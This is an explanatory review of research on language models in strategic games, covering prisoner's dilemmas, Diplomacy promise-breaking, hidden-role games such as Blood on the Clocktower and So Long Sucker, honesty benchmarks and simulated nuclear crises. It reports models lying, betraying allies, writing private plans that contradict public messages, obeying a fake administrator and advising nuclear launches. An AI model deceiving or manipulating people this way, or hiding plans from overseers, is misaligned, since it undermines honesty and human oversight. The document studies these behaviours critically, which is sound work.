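A stronger test would use a game in which the familiar advice is wrong. Pal and colleagues took a step towards this by using neutral wording, although a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. They also varied how much a player gained by defecting. Most models cooperated less as the gain rose, though in some cases cooperation rose and fell along the way. Claude kept using the Forgiver strategy as long as mutual cooperation gave a higher payoff than mutual defection.

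The same researchers had the models play matches of exactly ten rounds. Defecting in the last round gives a player a higher score whatever the opponent does. This textbook advice was surely in the models' training data, but only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The other four neither applied the advice nor derived it.

*CoopEval* gives clearer evidence that recent models respond to incentives. All six models defected in single-round dilemmas but cooperated when the game was repeated with the same partner. Cooperation dropped sharply when partners kept changing. Researchers had not previously tested AI agents on one of the games, the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Still, the contrast between single and repeated games is standard textbook material.

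An opponent that changes strategy in the middle of a match should be harder to handle with a fixed plan. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used such opponents to compare language models with ten people in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. The models adapt faster than people in the paper's results table (3.7 rounds against 5.4) but more slowly in its introduction, so the experiment is weak evidence either way. In any case, Tit for Tat adjusts to a changed opponent within one round without any reasoning.

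### Whether written reasons explain the moves

Payne and Alloui-Cros also offer the models' written reasons as evidence. Two language models labelled a 10% sample of these reasons according to whether each mentioned the length of the game or the opponent's behaviour. They agreed on 84% of the labels for length and 87% of those for opponents, but applied different standards to what counts as modelling an opponent.

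Two errors suggest, more clearly than the totals do, that the models' reasons affected their moves, though these are two examples chosen from thousands. In the 75% tournament, 146 of the Google model's labelled reasons mentioned the length of the game, and only one of these led to cooperation. In that one, the model had calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33, and four rounds would have justified cooperating. In another match, the OpenAI model wrongly recalled that its opponent had always cooperated, and it cooperated too.

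The OpenAI model cooperated in all 105 labelled decisions where it did not discuss its opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that thinking about the opponent makes the model more likely to defect, but the round number could also explain this correlation. In an opening round, the model has no past moves to discuss and little reason to retaliate, so it may be both less likely to discuss its opponent and more likely to cooperate. Comparing decisions from the same round with the same history could separate the two explanations.

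When a language model writes an explanation before the letter that gives its move, the explanation becomes part of its input and can influence the move. Testing whether it does requires changing what the model writes and checking whether the move changes too. Akata and colleagues came close to this test when they made GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, which improved its coordination. Written reasoning can therefore change play, though this does not show that any particular explanation is complete or honest. Models can also play consistently without written reasoning, as GPT-4o did when it followed Grim Trigger without exception after Pal and colleagues allowed it no explanation.

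Researchers can also have the model commit to a plan before play begins. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a program, which played the game. They ran each program against all 5,461 opponent histories that could arise in a seven-round game with four players. This approach removes the risk that a model misreads the record halfway through a match, and it lets researchers compare the description with the moves. The translation can still go wrong, because Willis and colleagues kept programs with faulty logic provided they ran. A model may also write a plan that differs from what it would do if asked for one move at a time.

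## Language models in games of negotiation and deception, 2022 to 2026

In the prisoner's dilemmas above, players could communicate only through their moves, but other games let them talk first. Game theorists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't directly change anyone's payoff. A promise to cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma is cheap talk, because a player who breaks it still scores 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates. Cheap talk affects a game only if the other players treat it as evidence of what the sender knows or plans to do.

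Talk matters more when three or more players can form alliances, or when some players have hidden roles that the others must work out. It also lets researchers look for broken promises and false statements by comparing what an agent wrote with what it then did.

### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate in private, then secretly write orders that all take effect at once. Units of equal strength block each other, so players usually need someone else's support to advance, but the rules don't require players to keep their promises. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres, the territories that sustain units.

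Meta's program Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe it as a fairly small language model combined with planning algorithms and trained extensively on human games. The planning algorithms chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to, and the language model wrote messages to fit those moves. Meta's researchers intended this to keep Cicero largely honest, since its messages would reflect its actual plans. Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who didn't know they were facing a program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

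Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, argued that Cicero deceived people anyway. In one game, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England, then told England it would help defend the North Sea. A partial defence is that Cicero kept revising its plans, so it could break a promise that had matched its plan when it sent the message. This defence is weaker when Cicero had already made the opposite arrangement with someone else.

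Cicero's result against people is also weak evidence that it was persuasive. According to Duffy and colleagues, a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than communication.

Researchers can test strategy separately from negotiation by removing the messages. *DipLLM* (2025) did this with a language model fine-tuned on Diplomacy. The model won 22.3% of its games against a pool of earlier programs that included Cicero without its search for equilibrium moves. Seven equal players would each win at most 14.3%. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), which tested general models such as GPT-4o and o1, first had them play without negotiation against passive opponents to check whether they could play at all.

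### General-purpose models in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets ordinary chat models play the full game without extra training. It describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model. Each model's score was the sum of the years it survived, the supply centres it held and a bonus for winning early. A model received 25 points for surviving until 1925, when the games ended. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the lowest-scoring model got 29.4.

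Duffy and colleagues also tested the top two models, o3 and Kimi-K2, without messages. The gap between the models grew from 0.65 points, well within chance (p = 0.79), to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that o3 had built such good relationships through talk that it was reluctant to take its allies' territory. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points for the two gaps, so the increase of 2.45 points is smaller than its own standard error of about 2.7.

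The prompt had a much larger effect. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the standard instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions to attack and to treat holding a position as a wasted turn. A model may therefore play Diplomacy cautiously because it has not been told that cautious play loses.

A separate experiment tested whether Turkey could persuade the other six powers, which all began by rating it an enemy, to improve their ratings in one round of negotiation. The researchers told the model playing Turkey which method to use, and Mistral-Small, another small model, played the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies moved a power away from "enemy" in 11% of cases. A command from a fake administrator did so in 31%, and it shifted ratings more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. This shows that one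 small model is easy to manipulate. The experiment measured only the ratings, which players could change without giving anything up, so it can't show how many powers would have stopped attacking Turkey.

### Counting broken promises

A simple way to measure deception in Diplomacy is to check how often players break their promises. Duffy and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o find the promises in France's messages and another check them against France's next orders. They did this for four models, over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the largest, 51.2%. The table shows the share broken for each kind of promise.

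| Model | Defence, such as non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Models differed in how often they broke promises partly because they promised different things. Joint attacks made up 48% of Kimi-K2's promises and 25% of Gemini's, and every model broke most such promises. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 but broken each kind at its own rate, it would have broken about 40% of its promises. The difference in mix therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two models.

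Duffy and colleagues think models keep the promises that require little sacrifice and break the ones that would limit them most. But some promises are also harder to keep than others. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas supporting another player's unit takes one exact order. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some promises were broken by mistake. Invalid orders alone can't explain why the models broke about 70% of their promises of support, but a model could also have misread the board or changed its plan after sending the message.

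The judges are another source of error. Three copies of GPT-4o, differing only in how much randomness they used, agreed on 84% of judgements in a sample of 50 messages. The reported kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.5, which implies that they would have agreed on about 68% by chance. Copies of one model can also make the same mistakes, so comparing their judgements with human ones would be a better check.

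Even a perfect count of broken promises would not measure lying, because a lie requires an intention to mislead when the message is sent, and a broken promise shows only what the player did later. The count also misses deception that involves no promise, such as a false story about a third player's plans.

### Agent Island

The game in *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) depends entirely on persuasion. Seven language models, identified by random labels, play an elimination contest modelled on the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the group, and then votes in secret to remove someone. The five eliminated players choose the winner from the last two, so a player who reaches the final by betraying others has to ask some of them for their votes.

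A player can win this game without lying, but the game's records show how hard it is to classify a betrayal. In a sample game that Murphy published, two players agreed in the first round not to vote against each other. By the third round they had renewed the pact, with exceptions for behaviour such as evasion or contradiction. When three players remained, one of the pair judged its ally's last speech slightly weaker than the third player's and voted its ally out. In its final speech, it cited this vote to the jury as proof that it put its rules before its friendships, but the jury chose the other finalist. A judge could count the vote against its ally as a broken promise or as a use of the agreed exceptions.

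Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and gave each model a skill score, λ. The chance that model i wins a game is its share of the total skill at the table:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇).

With two players, this is the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. Murphy's method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a range of plausible scores for each model and updates it with the results. Every model starts with an average score of 1. After the games, its estimated score is roughly

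(1 + wins) / (1 + sum of 1/S over its games),

where S is the total skill of the players in a game. Each game adds less to the bottom of the fraction when the opponents are strong, so losing to them lowers the score less. The totals depend on the scores being estimated, so a computer has to recalculate both repeatedly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected for each of seven equally skilled players. It scored 5.64, followed by two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex at 2.86. The results give a 99.8% probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilled than GPT-5.2, but only about 66% that GPT-5.2 is more skilled than GPT-5.3-codex. Murphy acknowledges that skill is slow to measure because each game has only one winner.

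Murphy also used the final votes to test whether models favour others from their own company. The analysis covered finals between models from two different companies and adjusted for some companies' finalists being more popular with all jurors. Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8).

| Finalist's company | Extra support from the same company's models (percentage points) | p-value |
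|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | 0.178 |

Only OpenAI's effect is clearly different from zero. The estimates for Google and xAI are too uncertain to show whether their models have any such preference.

The players were anonymous, so jurors could not have looked up which company made a finalist. They may have recognised a familiar way of writing, or preferred arguments like those they would have made themselves. The second explanation seems simpler because it requires no loyalty to a company. One test would be to have a neutral model rewrite every speech in the same style before the jury reads it.

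The preference also affects the ranking, as Murphy points out, because the formula assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Suppose a finalist has one juror from its own company, and the other four jurors are each equally likely to vote either way. Those four split evenly 3/8 of the time, and the fifth vote decides the game only in those cases. If the fifth juror is 15.7 percentage points more likely to vote for the finalist, the finalist's chance of winning rises by about 6 points. OpenAI had many models in the pool, so its finalists may have benefited often, but the effect is far too small to explain GPT-5.5's lead.

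### Teams of copies in Blood on the Clocktower

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published results from Blood on the Clocktower, a game that requires lying. The game secretly divides players into a good team and an evil team, and only the evil players know their teammates. The evil team's leader, the Demon, kills a player each night, and each day everybody votes on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon before the evil team has killed them off. Most players also have a special power, such as learning something about another player's role.

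Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ranked models using 386 games in which copies of one model played as the good team and copies of another played as the evil team. The games cost about $20,000 to run. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ranked highest. It was about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, the year's first new flagship model, released in February. That difference corresponds to Astra winning 92% of games between the two.

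In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, a player named Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who the evil players might be. Alex, a teammate, was the Baron, an evil role whose power still helps the team after the Baron dies, and he privately suggested that Harper accuse him. He pointed out that he was expendable, and if the good team had an Undertaker, who learns the role of an executed player, the Undertaker would back up Harper's story.

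Harper made the accusation and the good players executed Alex. The Undertaker then truthfully announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was real. Harper became the most trusted player in the game and kept killing good players at night until the evil team won.

The good team mistakenly treated Harper's correct accusation of Alex as proof that Harper was the Investigator. A real Investigator could have identified Alex, but so could the Demon, who knew from the start that Alex was evil. The accusation supported Harper's claim only to the extent that an evil team would be unwilling to sacrifice a member. Alex's plan worked because the good players gave too little weight to the possibility of such a sacrifice.

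Patel says the games also show that current models are limited in reasoning and in planning over a long game. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, an article about the experiment, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equal when playing evil, and that OpenAI's advantage came from playing good, because its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. If so, the ranking of the two companies in this game depends mostly on how well their models avoid being fooled.

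Using teams of copies makes the results easy to score, but if all the good players are one model and all the evil players another, a good player could find its opponents by looking for players who write differently from itself. Agent Island's voting results make this plausible, since models there favoured finalists from their own company without knowing the finalists' names. Games with mixed teams would show whether this shortcut matters, and whether a model coordinates as well with other models as with copies of itself.

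### Private reasoning and public messages

Many of these harnesses let a model write notes that the other players can't see. Notes that contradict a public message are better evidence of an intention to mislead than a broken promise is.

An informal experiment described in the online post *So Long Sucker* had language models play the four-player game of that name, which John Nash and other game theorists designed in 1950. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win, so every alliance has to end. The post reports 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted its public statements. In one, a model privately planned to join Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while publicly proposing to Yellow that they work together.

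The method finds nothing if a model writes no private notes. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS never used the private channel in 146 games, although it made many promises and proposals. The post compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech by someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. But an empty channel is also weak evidence of indifference to the truth, because the model might have worked out a lie without writing it there, or might not have been good at using the tool.

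Written notes are also an incomplete record of how a model reached its decision, as the prisoner's dilemma experiments showed. A model that expects researchers to read its notes could leave a plan out of them. Although contradictions are good evidence of deception, finding none is therefore poor evidence that a model was honest.

Looking for false statements can also miss skilful deception. In another of Patel's games, a good player correctly accused someone of being the Demon. An evil player, who could become the new Demon if the old one died, joined in the accusation. She added that if the game continued after the execution, the group should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. His claim was true, and executing him would have made the evil team win immediately. She knew the game would continue because she would take over as Demon. Her private reasoning revealed the plan, but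 someone checking her public accusation against the facts would have marked it as correct.

### Detection by opponents

Researchers can also measure deception by how often it succeeds. *Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* proposes a tournament based on the party game Two Truths and One Lie. One model writes two true statements and one false one, others try to spot the lie, and the models swap roles. Researchers know which statement the liar intended as false, so they don't have to infer intent from notes or broken promises. Random guessing finds the lie a third of the time, which gives a baseline.

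A detection rate depends on both the model that lies and the model that tries to catch it. If one model spots another's lies 60% of the time, the detector may be good at spotting lies or the liar may be bad at hiding them, and only games with other partners can show which. The scoring must also penalise false accusations, because a player who accuses everybody will catch every liar. Two Truths and One Lie avoids this problem by making the detector choose one statement.

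Longer games mix lying with other skills. An evil player in Clocktower can win by choosing the right people to kill, or because the good team votes carelessly. Scoring each role separately helps a little to isolate lying. Clocktower Radio, another ranking based on the game, has each pair of models play mirrored games and reports how often each wins as good and as evil. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* also scores models by role, in Werewolf games with two wolves against four villagers. But a model's win rate as a wolf still reflects all of its play, so it can be high even if the model's lies fail.

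### From ability to willingness

A model that lies well as the Demon in Clocktower shows that it can deceive, but this is very little evidence about whether it would lie to a user, because it was following the rules of a game in which everyone expects lies. A model that refused to deceive would just be bad at the game. The same limit applies to the Diplomacy experiment in which the researchers told the model playing Turkey to lie.

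A game provides better evidence of a model's willingness to deceive if honesty is also a reasonable way to win. Agent Island comes closer to this, though Murphy notes that the models had nothing at stake and might behave differently if they did. Even in So Long Sucker, where players must eventually betray each other, they don't have to lie about it. A player could openly offer an alliance that lasts only while it suits both sides.

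Tests outside games can measure willingness to lie more directly. Scale Labs' *MASK*, developed with the Center for AI Safety, first finds out what a model believes about a factual question. It then pressures the model to say something else and checks whether it contradicts that belief. This separates lying from being wrong, since a model that sincerely repeats a false belief counts as honest. The result still depends on the kinds of pressure the designers chose.

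A model's willingness to deceive may also depend on who the other players are. In So Long Sucker games against different models, Google's Gemini 3 set up a fictional "alliance bank" to make exploiting the others look legitimate. When four copies of Gemini 3 played each other, the bank never appeared in 16 games, and the copies instead agreed to take turns fairly. The model may cooperate with equals and exploit weaker opponents, but the copies may also have found it easy to agree because they tended to propose the same plan. Sixteen games are too few to settle the matter, since a tactic used in 17% of games would still fail to appear in 16 games about one time in twenty. Running Gemini against an equally strong model from another company would help separate the effect of an opponent's strength from that of its similarity to Gemini.

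## Simulated nuclear crises and the dispute over why models escalate, 2024 to 2026

The rules of a game can reward threats and attacks as well as lies, which makes a model's willingness to do any of these hard to judge from how it plays. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis and recorded how far the models escalate the threat or use of force. Some of these games ended in nuclear strikes. Researchers disagree about whether the main cause of escalation is the models' training, the texts they learned from or the design of the games.

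### The first war games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a country for 14 simulated days. Each day, an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Most escalated even when the game began without a conflict.

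Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter tested this by partly repeating the game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking each agent to write private notes about ways to de-escalate before it acted. Over ten runs, the average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell from about six to none.

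Making the model's word choices almost deterministic also cut the score, to 3.33. This may be partly because a single action could add up to 60 points but subtract at most 2, so random choices would tend to raise the average. These results come from one small model, but neither change altered the model itself, so much of its escalation depended on the harness.

Neither experiment included people, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move war game between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to act out a discussion between team members or just state the team's actions.

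### Payne's crisis game

Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had worked on the 2025 prisoner's dilemma tournaments, then built a longer game between two fictional nuclear powers. The players in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

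On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and chose both a public signal of what it would do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The model chose its action from a menu of 30 options, which it saw only as verbal descriptions. Behind each option was a number:

| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
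| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Carry out several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

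The side with the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps on the menu. Only the player who had the accident knew that the increase was accidental.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by the deadline, the side with more territory won. The win counts in the table below exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself. The last three columns include those games and count both players, so each model has 14 appearances.

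| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with deadline | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. It reached 450 in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. Leaving out its game against itself changes the open-ended figure to one in four, but that split would still arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the type of game made no difference.

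The deadline may not be the reason, though, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. One prompt warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told the player that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another said that defeat would mean the end of the country's independence. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the story. He also mentions first-strike games without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 still held back. These support his reading, but he doesn't say how many there were. Playing the same story with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

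### Unused concessions and misleading signals

No player chose any of the eight options below zero, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any player took was to return to the positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne calls this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made the models unable to make concessions.

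The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Against the same opposing move, a concession gained less territory or lost more than a more escalatory action would have, and surrender lost the game. Milder actions preserved a country's forces, but only territory counted towards victory. A person trying to win would have had the same reason to ignore those eight options.

Payne also argues that Claude built trust to exploit it. 84% of Claude's low-level actions matched its signals, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had signalled. Part of this pattern comes from sorting the turns by action, because even a player that departs from its signals at random will tend to exceed them on its highest actions. Payne writes in an appendix that players saw each other's signals only on the following turn, so a false signal could affect a player's reputation but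 could not mislead the opponent about that turn's move.

Opponents usually did not back down after nuclear threats and strikes. They de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up. He doesn't report the rate after other actions, so it is unclear whether the nuclear actions made de-escalation more or less likely.

### What the 95% figure counts

The most widely reported result was that 95% of the games went nuclear, but accounts differ on what that means. Payne uses the figure in one passage for the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons (125 or more), and in another for the share with tactical nuclear use (450 or more). Each works out at 20 of 21 games, and both can be true. GPT-5.2 stayed below 125 in one of its appearances, and when it played itself, neither side went above 125.

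The coverage mixed up these measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, to signalling by both sides and to tactical use on one page. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that all the models repeatedly used tactical weapons in nearly all the simulations, but GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only 9 of its 14 appearances. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* comes closer, since at least one model used a tactical weapon in 20 of the 21 games.

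Even the claim that a tactical nuclear weapon was used in 20 of 21 games may be an overstatement, because the category "450 or more" includes the options at 850 and 950, which are threats. A player who went straight to threatening cities would count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne reports three cases in which players made strategic threats without the nuclear threshold having been crossed, but does not say whether any of the 20 games counts only because of such a threat. The safest description is that at least one side reached 450 or higher on the menu in 20 of 21 games.

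Twenty-one games also leave a wide margin for chance. Let P be the share of games that would reach this level if Payne could repeat the tournament indefinitely. A standard 95% interval contains every value of P that satisfies

|20/21 − P| ≤ 1.96 × √(P(1 − P)/21).

This gives a range of about 77% to 99%. The calculation assumes the games are independent and covers only random error, not any systematic bias towards escalation from the stories, the menu or the scoring.

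### GPT-5.2's two all-out wars

The table shows GPT-5.2 reaching 1,000 (all-out war) twice, but it did not choose that level either time. According to Payne's main text, it chose 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and accidents raised both to 1,000. This fits the accident rule, since 950 is one step below 1,000 and 725 is three. The only deliberate choice of all-out war was Gemini's.

The paper's footnotes are inconsistent about whether GPT-5.2 chose 1,000 or reached it by accident. Four of them state that it chose 1,000, but two of those describe a turn for which two other footnotes give 725. The accident version is more likely to be right, because it also appears in a figure caption and in Payne's online summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), which states that all-out war happened a couple of times by accident and once by choice.

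Whether GPT-5.2 chose 1,000 or reached it by accident matters because Payne takes these two games as evidence that training restrained the model even when it faced defeat. In one game, the model described its strikes as limited to military targets and away from population centres. Payne's argument would fail if the model had chosen 1,000. Even if it reached 1,000 by accident, two games are weak evidence of a lasting limit on what the model will do.

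### Explanation one: the models' training

Payne's best evidence that the models themselves matter is that they behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and ended after 16 turns.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. People tend to mark down aggressive answers, so a model might learn to avoid escalation even when escalating would help it win. On this view, the training sets a high threshold for escalation, but a model facing certain defeat can still cross it. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

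A later experiment shows how much the same model's restraint can vary between games. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent ran each version 30 times, and the table gives the share of runs in which each of several models advised a launch.

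| Model and language of the prompt | Country far behind | Countries level | Country far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, English | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, English | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2, English | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 advised a launch every time in English, even when its country was about to win anyway. This result does not fit a general description of the model as restrained, or as restrained until it faces defeat. But the models also differed greatly when given the same goal and the same menu. When the country was far ahead, Claude Opus never advised a launch and GPT-5.2 always did. The result therefore depends on both the model and the game, and neither alone is enough to predict it.

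### Explanation two: the texts the models learned from

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' escalation to the writing about nuclear strategy in their training data. The best-known books analyse threats, commitment and resolve, while much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Training on this material would expose a model to many arguments for escalating and few for backing down.

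This would help explain the unused concessions, and Payne also suggests that Cold War writing may have shaped the models' view of tactical weapons. The main weakness is that Panda and Reddie did not measure the training texts or test the effect of changing them. Models from different companies probably learned from much of the same strategic writing, so that writing alone can't easily explain why they behaved so differently.

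Touchent's results give the idea some indirect support. With its country far ahead, Claude Sonnet advised a launch in 93% of runs when Touchent gave it an English prompt and told it to reason in English, and in 37% when he told it to reason in Japanese. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, which may have affected the model's reasoning. But five of the nine models advised a launch in most runs whatever the language. Adding the instruction to reason in English had also raised Claude's rate from 40% to 93%, so a small change to the prompt had about as large an effect as the change of language.

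A more direct test would compare a model before and after its makers trained it on human feedback. Rivera and colleagues included one model without that training, GPT-4-Base, and Elbaum and Panter note that it escalated more than the others. This result would follow from Panda and Reddie's explanation if the original texts favour escalation and later training reduces it. But GPT-4-Base also follows instructions less precisely and received a shorter record of the game, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

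### Explanation three: the goals and menus of the games

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, suspect that the games themselves cause the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

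League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In both of these games, they had let Red decide what it wanted. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and that game ended in nuclear strikes.

League and Dawson say these games can't settle the question because they ran each version only a few times. If they ran the second and third versions three times each, and three of the six games escalated for reasons unrelated to the version, all three would be games of the third version one time in twenty. Models' answers can also vary widely between identical runs. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation.

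All the games also used free moves, so they provide no evidence about menus. League and Dawson don't say whether Red kept its new weapons in the third version. If it did, the objective may have mattered only in combination with the weapons. Even if the objective caused the escalation, the model still had to decide that a border dispute was worth a nuclear strike. Another model might have pursued the same objective by negotiating.

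Other experiments support the broader point that instructions affect escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland. Adding text that encouraged coercion raised the share of escalatory actions from 10.7% to 28.6%, and all eight models escalated more. With text about binding legal norms instead, the share was 10.9%.

The evidence about menus is weaker. Jensen and colleagues always offered their eight models, one of which was GPT-5.2, a menu that included nuclear threats and nuclear use. Yet the models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. So a menu with nuclear options does not by itself lead models to use nuclear weapons, at least when they make a single decision and no opponent responds.

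In a smaller check, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the menu and let the models propose something else. The models proposed alternatives in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear questions. At least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of these 40 proposals to the model's usual choice. Of the other 12, eight were milder or more cooperative and four were more forceful. This suggests that a fixed menu can exclude some milder answers, but the numbers are small.

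### An experiment to separate goals from menus

League and Dawson propose keeping the model version and the story fixed while varying whether players receive a goal or choose their own, and whether they pick moves from a list or write them freely. This makes four versions of the game. A, B, C and D are the shares of runs that escalate in each.

| | Listed moves | Free moves |
|---|---|---|
| Goal given by the game | A | B |
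| Goal chosen by the player | C | D |

League and Dawson's first two games belong in D and their third in B. League and Dawson treat Payne's games as an example of A, though his prompts often implied a goal through the stakes without stating one. Comparing these studies directly would be misleading because they also used different stories and scoring.

The average effect of giving a goal is (A + B)/2 − (C + D)/2, and the average effect of listing the moves is (A + C)/2 − (B + D)/2. A third quantity, (A − B) − (C − D), shows whether the list matters more when the game also sets the goal. The possible results would point to different explanations:

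| Where escalation is common | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A and B | Given goals cause it, with or without a list |
| A and C | Lists cause it, with or without a given goal |
| A only | It takes a given goal and a list together |
| All four | The cause is the model or something else that all four versions share, such as the story |
| None | The earlier results came from something this experiment left out, such as a deadline, the scoring or a different model |

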